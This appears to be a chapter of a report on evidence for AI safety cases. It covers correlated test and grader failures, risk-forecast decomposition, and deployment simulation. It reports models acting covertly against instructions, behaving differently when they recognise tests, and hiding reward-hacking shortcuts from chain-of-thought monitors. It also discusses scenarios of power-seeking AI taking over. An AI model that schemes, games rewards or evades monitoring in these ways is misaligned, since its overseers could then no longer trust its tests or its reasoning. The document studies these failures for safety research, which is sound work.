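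### Separate teams, same mistakes

One defence is to have separate teams do the work. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that several programs written independently from the same specification would rarely be wrong at the same time, so a vote among them would be very reliable. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

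The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on roughly 130 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, so it doesn't show how large the effect will be elsewhere, but it rules out independence in this case beyond reasonable doubt.

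A follow-up by Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made the same logical error. In other cases, different errors made programs fail on the same unusual inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams that never meet will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

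P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. Independence would give only (E[θ])², and this is right only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 5% of inputs are hard, programs fail on a fifth of those, and they never fail on the rest. Each program then fails 1% of the time. Independence implies that two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, but they actually do so once in 500. The teams don't need to copy from one another for this to happen. They only need to find the same things difficult.

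### Shared weaknesses in AI safety evidence

A developer's evidence may come from hundreds of tests run by several teams and still depend on a few common assumptions. One is that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Weak instructions or tools lower the scores on many capability tests at once, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on the security benchmark described earlier. A developer that used the same poor set-up for its hacking, biology and AI research tests would get reassuring results on all of them.

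Another assumption is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine every behavioural test at once. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model behaves well, a 15% chance that it misbehaves in ways the tests would reveal, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves but recognises tests and behaves well in them. If the tests find no misbehaviour, they rule out the second possibility, and the developer should now put about 94% on the model behaving well and 6% on it hiding its misbehaviour. More tests of the same kind would not reduce that 6%, because a model that recognises the tests would pass those too.

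There is some evidence that evaluation awareness changes results. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly against instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The rate at which the models mentioned that they might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common.

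The rise in spoken awareness is too small to explain the whole improvement. Even if every additional case of spoken awareness had prevented a covert action, the rise would account for about half of the fall in covert actions in o4-mini and a sixth of the fall in o3. Unspoken awareness could account for more, but these figures don't measure it.

The bias may also make a model look worse. Research quoted in the newsletter onexerxes found that Google's Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even when its reasoning described the test as contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more frequent. A bad result may therefore exaggerate how much a model misbehaves in real use. The shared weakness remains, because the developer can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction. Tests that imitate real use more closely, discussed later, are partly meant to reduce this bias.

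Automated grading can also make several tests fail together. Developers have too many test answers for people to read, so they often use a language model to mark them. If the grader fails to recognise some kind of dangerous answer, every test that relies on it will miss that kind of answer. Adding a thousand prompts or repeating the tests with a second red team doesn't fix this if the same grader marks all the answers.

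### When the written reasoning stops being informative

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, usually with another model's help, for signs of cheating or bad intent. The same evidence can support the sub-claims that the model wasn't holding back its abilities, that it didn't suspect a test, and that a monitor would detect misconduct after release. If the chain of thought stops reflecting what the model is doing, all of these sub-claims lose support together.

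According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made clear that monitoring this reasoning is the company's main bet, but has also written that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The commentary also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026, can do more than its predecessor without written reasoning and has better control over what it writes.

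Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes how training itself can cause the problem. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without properly doing the task. Over the run, terms related to these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A developer that relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the shortcuts were going away.

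In the solutions themselves, however, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. The pressure was tested in only one small run, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

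Google noticed the discrepancy because it could also detect shortcuts from the solutions. An argument without a second check like this is more vulnerable to misleading reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique of similar training errors at Anthropic, warns that later models may partly inherit the misleading reasoning if a developer uses the affected model's reasoning to start their training. One error could then weaken the evidence for several generations of models. The critique adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, which limited the damage to the report's argument.

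### Language models tend to agree on wrong answers

Using several graders from different companies helps a developer avoid one grader's blind spots only if the other graders don't share them. Suppose three graders each miss 10% of dangerous answers and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same answers, it misses 10%, the same as a single grader.

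In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using results from more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

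Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes would not explain the other main result in the field, from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected between accurate models, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. They also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

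Eckhardt and Lee's explanation applies here too. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models are likely to find the same questions hard. This affects forecasts as well as grading. In SaferAI's cyber study, one model played all five invented specialists, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues propose using a panel of only language models to estimate the probabilities of sub-claims. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the panel can make the same error every time.

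### How much a hundred correlated results are worth

Statisticians can express this loss of information as an effective number of independent results. Take n sub-predictions, and suppose that each pair has the same correlation r. If a single result has variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent results would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

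m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This correction earlier reduced three million reworded prompts to 880,000. For 100 sub-predictions with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 100/30.7, or the equivalent of about three independent sub-predictions.

| Number of sub-predictions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

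The effective number of sub-predictions can't exceed 1/r, however many a forecaster adds. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes sub-predictions much more likely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing, learning that one has failed raises the chance for any other to 37%.

Correlated failures make a track record much less informative. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 sub-predictions a 90% chance. If the results are independent, the share that comes true will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the typical error is about 17 points. A score of 97 out of 100 would then hardly distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one who was lucky that the shared cause of failure didn't occur.

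The formula describes the precision of an average and assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. It describes rare shared failures poorly, and those often matter most. In the beta-factor table, a β of 10% made all three barriers eleven times as likely to fail together, yet it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between any two barriers. An analyst who measured that correlation in a small sample might easily dismiss it as noise.

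### Putting the shared cause into the model

The most direct remedy is to give the common cause its own place in the risk model. If C is the shared condition, the chance that every barrier fails is

P(all fail) = P(C) × P(all fail | C) + P(not C) × P(all fail | not C)

In the cyber example, C might be that the developer has misunderstood how attackers would use the model. The same misunderstanding would affect the ability tests, the safeguards and the monitoring. Suppose that C has a 5% chance of being true and that each barrier then fails 80% of the time. To keep the overall failure rate of each barrier at 10%, it must fail about 6.3% of the time when C is false. If the barriers are independent once C is settled, the total is

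0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 2.6%

About 99% of that risk comes from the first term. Halving each barrier's ordinary failure rate of 6.3% would leave the total at 2.6%, while reducing the chance of C from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 0.5%. A developer with these numbers should spend its next month checking its assumptions about attackers, even if several individual tests could also be better.

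AI risk estimates don't usually include such conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published work quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. It recommends Bayesian networks and copulas (functions that join separate probability distributions and specify how the variables depend on each other). The cyber models in the previous section partly account for dependence, because the AI's benchmark score affects every stage of an attack. But each stage otherwise depends only on the one before it, so the formula can't include a hidden condition that affects all the stages.

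Analysts can also vary their belief in a shared assumption and see how much confidence in the top-level claim changes. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) does this for one assumption, using a method that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. Confidence in the top-level claim fell as confidence in the assumption fell. Analysts can run this check without agreeing on a single best estimate for the assumption.

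Software can't find the shared causes, because the diagram of a safety argument doesn't include them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that drawing a Bayesian network from an argument is a creative act. The network's probabilities are also hard to estimate, and any cause that nobody has thought of will be missing from it.

### Using different kinds of evidence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the analysis to teams that use different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail becomes

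P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods find the same inputs hard. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, it is negative, and the combination does better than independence. Two very different methods of moderate quality can therefore be worth more than two copies of the best one.

For AI, this is a reason to combine behavioural tests with evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as studies of its internal workings or trials with human users. Google's training run is a small example, since the solutions revealed what the written reasoning no longer did. But methods that look different can share people, data and assumptions. Barrett and colleagues note that the teams for detecting attacks, revising the safety case and shutting down the model might all depend on the same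 budget and research. Nobody can reliably measure in advance how diverse the evidence is, and a developer has an incentive to count its own as diverse.

### Testing the shared assumption directly

A developer that can name the shared assumption may be able to test it. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example from ordinary software. One specification determines both the program and the test oracle, which, like an automated grader, decides whether each output is correct. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, and the oracle may accept the program's mistakes. With their starting numbers, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. If the engineers first require strong evidence that the specification is testable, that chance falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the numbers are invented, so the example can't predict how much a real developer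 would gain, but it shows how checking the specification can make every later test more informative.

AI developers have similar options. They can ask people to re-mark a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it passed as safe. They can train a model to hide an ability, then test whether a team that doesn't know about it can get the model to show it. For readable reasoning, a July 2025 position paper by around forty researchers, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to build standard tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and to publish the results when they release a model (TNW, 2026).

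If most of the remaining doubt is about the shared assumption, these checks are more useful than another hundred ordinary tests. But they can still have the weakness they are meant to detect. Human markers may miss the same technical danger as the grader, and a model that recognises ordinary tests might also recognise a test for that ability. A team that trains a model to hide an ability knows what is hidden and roughly how, but a model that learned to hide something during normal training might do it in a way the team never tried.

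## Does breaking a forecast into parts make it more accurate?

Combining probabilities correctly helps little if splitting the question makes the estimates worse. In experiments, splitting has made estimates much more accurate when the whole was hard to guess and the parts were familiar, but it has often made them less accurate otherwise. Most of this evidence is about quantities, such as how much tobacco a country grows. Researchers know much less about how splitting affects forecasts of whether an event will happen, which are the kind that safety arguments depend on.

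### Experiments with almanac questions

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 business students up to five questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share of people who smoked, how much each smoker smoked and how many cigarettes make a pound, and simple arithmetic then gave the total. The people who broke the questions into parts didn't know the true answers at the time.

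The measure of error was a ratio, so if the true answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of five. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. The students took the test in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons between the methods. Decomposition did worse in one comparison and had a statistically significant advantage in nine.

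Decomposition helped most where the students knew least. They could already guess the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3, which left little room for improvement. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia schools had sent to a radio contest. In one group, the median direct answer was off by a factor of 831 and the median decomposed answer by a factor of 148, which is much closer but still too far off to be useful. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own decompositions did slightly worse than 11 who were given one, though this could easily be chance.

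A later experiment had more mixed results. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested 280 people on ten questions. The table gives the factor by which a typical answer was wrong.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat the world produces in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
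| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
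| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical improvement as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Among the four smaller quantities, decomposition improved only the estimate for the coin, and it made the estimate of Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse.

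Breaking up the immigrant question failed because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. Participants disagreed as much about each part as about the answer, and their errors tended to compound. The median participant's estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of about two. MacGregor and Armstrong say that Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) avoided this problem in *Divide and Conquer?* by giving participants the population figure.

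Decomposition also did little to make people aware of their errors. Participants who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For those who used decomposition, the figures were 33% and 9%.

A one-in-ten-million annual chance of catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, so it meets one of the conditions for decomposition to help. But while people have a fair idea of how many families own cars, nobody has comparable knowledge of how often a new safeguard fails against a skilled attacker.

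### When errors in the parts cancel out

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in a decomposed probability from the characteristics of its parts. A simple version for products makes the main conditions clear. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying estimates means adding their errors. If each of n factors has a typical error of σ on this scale, and the errors of any two factors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the product is

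σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)r))

The correlation here is between errors in the estimates. Estimates of two unrelated events can have correlated errors, for instance because the same pessimist made both.

Suppose estimates of the four factors in SaferAI's equation for cyber damage are each typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be off by a factor of 1.5², or about 2.3. If all four estimates are too high or all four are too low, the product will be off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. A direct guess that is typically off by a factor of 10 would be worse in both cases. But if the factors are harder to estimate than this, the direct guess could be more accurate.

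| Typical error in each of four factors | Product, independent errors | Product, correlation of 0.3 | Product, all errors lean the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.1 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 6.8 times | 16 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 21 times | 81 times |

When each factor is off by three times, decomposition is barely more accurate than the direct guess even if the errors are independent, and a moderate correlation makes it twice as bad. Adding factors is also risky, because if all the errors are in the same direction, six factors that are each off by 1.5 times do worse than the direct guess. The low estimates from the simulated experts in SaferAI's study compounded in this way.

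MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, similarly warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

### Weaker evidence for events

Safety arguments mostly need the probabilities of events, and few experiments have tested whether decomposition improves estimates of them. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher compared direct and decomposed estimates by graduate business students on 32 general-knowledge questions. For the decomposed estimates, students considered a related event and gave the probability of the answer if the event occurred and if it did not. These estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated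 the test. The result is encouraging, but the questions had known answers, and each involved one related event rather than a long chain.

The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of a common forecasting method, multiplying the probabilities of several conditions, and found almost none. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The successes in that review mostly involved data series, where forecasters estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. A reader of an earlier version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, pointed out that people who have to decompose a question usually spend longer thinking about it, so an improvement might come from the extra effort.

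### Listing more ways for something to happen

The wording of a decomposition can also change people's answers. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. People asked for the chance that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" give a higher figure than people asked about "a natural cause", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler found the effect in doctors and students.

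In their theory, a description H gathers a certain amount of support, s(H), from whatever evidence comes to mind, and its alternative A gathers s(A). The judged probability is

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Spelling out the cases in H, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise its support, s(H). If the support for "an attacker succeeds" is 2 and the support for "no attacker succeeds" is 8, the judged probability of a successful attack is 20%. Listing possible attacks might raise the support for success to 3, and the probability to 27%, even though no one has learned anything new. Unpacking the alternative, for example by listing the safeguards, lowers the probability again.

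In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman (2024) describes making a similar mistake. In September 2022, Hickman, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, had to forecast whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman thought of many ways Xi could lose the position, gave each a small probability, and ended up with a 72% chance that Xi would stay. Other forecasters on the same site gave 94%, and Xi did stay. It was easy to think of more ways Xi could lose the position, but very hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

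Later experiments suggest that unpacking doesn't always raise the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when they listed typical cases, and lower estimates when they listed unusual ones. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies in which added detail often made an event seem less likely. They concluded that people find a more complicated description harder to process and treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A safety report that lists obscure attacks could therefore make readers less worried.

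A rise after unpacking isn't necessarily an error, either. Someone who had forgotten about an attack route should raise their estimate when reminded of it. The experiments show that people answer the same question inconsistently, but not which answer is better.

### Multiplying a long chain of conditions

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 1.6% (0.5⁶). By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied about 74%.

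The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, people who multiply a chain of stages tend to get a result that is too low, for three reasons:

- They don't sufficiently revise their view of later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones went well.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
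- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, a weak candidate has a 40% chance, and there is a 20% chance that a given candidate is strong. Before any results are known, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%, but the real chance of passing all six stages is 11%, because a candidate who passes the early stages is more likely to be strong. After passing four, the candidate is probably strong and has a 72% chance of passing the last two.

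Trump's nomination also illustrates the second mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

The third mistake can push an estimate in either direction, depending on how the analyst sets up the problem. If each of six stages has a true probability of 90%, the chance of passing all six is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% for each gets 26%. If ten separate routes to disaster each have a true probability of 0.1%, the total is about 1%, but someone unwilling to go below 1% for each gets nearly 10%. A developer could therefore get a reassuring figure by listing the steps an attacker has to complete, and a critic could get an alarming one by listing the ways safeguards could fail.

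Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, but Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each probability assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that there was only one realistic route to revival. He granted that it is very hard to imagine being surprised several times and revise one's beliefs as much as the real surprises would require.

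Kaufman also argued that two bad examples aren't enough to judge whether a method works, and that businesses often use this one to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share of visitors who complete each step, then multiply those shares. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share. That is plausible, but a business can usually measure how many earlier visitors completed each step. The objection remains strong for events that have never happened, because the analyst has to imagine the stages leading up to them.

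### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a well-known use of the method in AI safety. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Carlsmith breaks this claim into premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his probabilities next to Hickman's for the same premises.

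| Premise | Carlsmith | Hickman |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build sufficiently powerful AI systems | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 80% |
| Some of the dangerous ones try to gain power over people, with serious effects | 65% | 60% |
| Some succeed in taking power from humanity as a whole | 40% | 55% |
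| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 5% | 16% |

The table shows where Hickman and Carlsmith disagree, which their totals alone would not. Hickman's total is about three times Carlsmith's, and the third premise accounts for a factor of two.

Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low. As Hickman recounts, Carlsmith noticed that if the systems had a 65% chance of existing, a total of 5% implied about a 92% chance that things would be fine once they did. Carlsmith didn't expect to feel so confident when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. The estimate later rose to more than 10%, although none of the premises had come true or proved false in the meantime. Carlsmith had compared the product with a direct judgement about part of the question and found that they disagreed.

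Reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities ranging from far below 1% to more than 75%. Those who found one premise likely tended to find others likely too, although there were too few reviewers to rule out chance. General optimism or pessimism about technology could produce this pattern, and would widen the range of overall probabilities. If one reviewer's figure for each of six premises is 1.5 times another's, multiplying the six figures makes their overall probabilities differ by a factor of about 11.

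The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Because every premise has to be true, the argument allows only one path to disaster, and blocking any step prevents it. Lifland pointed out that one could just as easily list the few ways for things to go well, and that the risk might then look much higher. The choice of structure matters even when the same person supplies the numbers. Hickman got 16% from Carlsmith's premises but 1.7% from a colleague's decomposition, which split the question into whether AI would have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause doom, and whether all three would coincide.

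### Do AI forecasters gain from decomposition?

AI systems can break hundreds of questions into parts with little effort, which makes the method easier to test. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They sampled 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a certain drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched them and gave forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro read all of this and made the final forecast. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them.

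When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. That version also had more research to draw on, some of it gathered two days later. The whole gain came from better calibration. The part of the score that measures calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The sub-questions may therefore have helped mainly by making the final forecasts less extreme or less biased. Gemini used the sub-forecasts as evidence and didn't have to multiply them together.

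Just telling a model to break a forecast into parts seems to do little for accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and one to break the question up by time improved it by 0.008. Both differences could be due to chance. A prompt to start from a prior probability and update it with evidence (Bayesian reasoning) made the score clearly worse, by 0.03.

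*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' direct answers agreed with the answers implied by their own probabilities for the parts. The decomposed answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of the items, depending on the model. Decomposition slightly reduced the average error for only three of the seven models. The models' probabilities for the possible cases added up to almost exactly 100%, so arithmetic errors do not explain these results.

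Models may also choose the wrong parts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the sub-questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had a model forecast the same event many times and listed the factual questions that the forecasts disagreed about and that could have changed the conclusion. For one basketball game, the model predicted that free throws might matter, but its forecasts disagreed about how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the predicted and observed lists overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had randomly shuffled the sub-questions between them.

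Most of the models in that study were small, and larger ones might do better. The method also misses any sub-question that every forecast gets wrong in the same way. Still, a developer that asks a model once for the key assumptions in a safety argument shouldn't expect a complete list. Comparing many separate attempts takes more work but finds more of the assumptions.

### Making better use of decomposition

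Before relying on a decomposition, a developer can check whether its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking a group of people to estimate both. If the group agrees more closely on the whole than on the parts, the direct estimate is safer. Where someone has already measured a part, that value should replace the guess.

Estimating the overall probability directly also helps, preferably before seeing the result of multiplying the parts. Suppose a developer puts the chance of all three barriers failing at 2%, then multiplies three 10% failure rates and gets 0.1%. The gap is a reason to look for a missing route to failure or a shared cause, and to reconsider how likely the second barrier is to fail once the first has failed. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such gaps as useful information. In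 its example, a forecaster starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and finds that the new estimates imply 13%.

The more reliable of the two figures should get more weight when they are combined. Suppose the direct guess is typically off by a factor of 10 and the product by a factor of 2.3, and their errors are independent. Averaging them equally on a log scale gives an estimate that is typically off by a factor of about 3.4, which is worse than the product alone. If both are typically off by a factor of 3, the average is off by a factor of only about 2.2. To choose the weights, the developer needs some record of how accurate each method has been on settled questions.

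A second decomposition with the opposite structure guards against both biases described above. For example, one analyst can list what an attacker has to achieve, while another lists the ways the safeguards could fail. Hickman recommends averaging several decompositions and giving more weight to the more convincing ones. This still requires judgement, because the result depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average of Hickman's 16.1% and 1.7% is 8.9%, while the average on a log scale is 5.2%.

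Having different people estimate different parts makes it less likely that one person's optimism will affect every factor. But it also makes it more likely that each expert will imagine a different attack, a danger that Murray and colleagues described. The developer can reduce that danger by giving everyone the same detailed scenario and telling them which earlier steps to assume have succeeded.

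## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

Tests before release can predict how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use, usually to within a factor of two. But in the fullest study so far, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The study covers fairly common and mostly mild failures, such as lying about a web search. These failures are relevant to only some of the sub-claims in a safety argument, but they happen often enough for a developer to score its forecasts within weeks.

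### Grading a developer's predictions

Users put a model in far more situations than any set of tests can cover. Test results are therefore useful only if the developer understands what they imply for untested situations. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposed a way to measure that understanding. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of one set of tests, predicts the results of a second set that it has not run, and is graded on its predictions.

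Chan's main example is a regulator that has to approve risky models before release. The regulator writes new tests that resemble the ones the developer submitted but use a wider variety of inputs. The developer's staff then read a description of each new test and predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. They do this in a monitored setting where they can't run the tests. If their predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release.

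A raw score can mislead. If the model fails nearly every test, anyone who always predicts failure will score almost perfectly, even though someone who guesses at random on 20 such tests will get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into training it. A developer that can't beat this group probably doesn't understand its model very well.

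Developers could cheat in several ways. Staff might secretly run the hidden tests before making their predictions, or adjust the results afterwards if the developer runs the tests. They might also deliberately overestimate a model's dangerous abilities, because a regulator has good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Chan proposes limiting what staff know and can do, grading their reasoning as well as their predictions, and penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate. But if the limits are too strict, nobody could make accurate predictions even about a well-understood model.

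Chan also doubts that the exercise is always worthwhile. A developer that is unsure about its tests could run more of them, and if the model passes those too, it may not matter that some results were surprising. Grading predictions would also be of little use if all developers predicted about equally well. The first objection is weaker for situations that nobody can test before release, because decision-makers then have only predictions to rely on. But skill at predicting other tests is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting real use. Checking that directly requires comparing forecasts with what a released model did.

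### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026. Its method, deployment simulation, replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose past conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
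2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, using an automated audit.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

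Because the grader's instructions stay the same, the developer can't redefine a misbehaviour after seeing the results. But the grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast can look accurate even if the grader misses some kind of lie.

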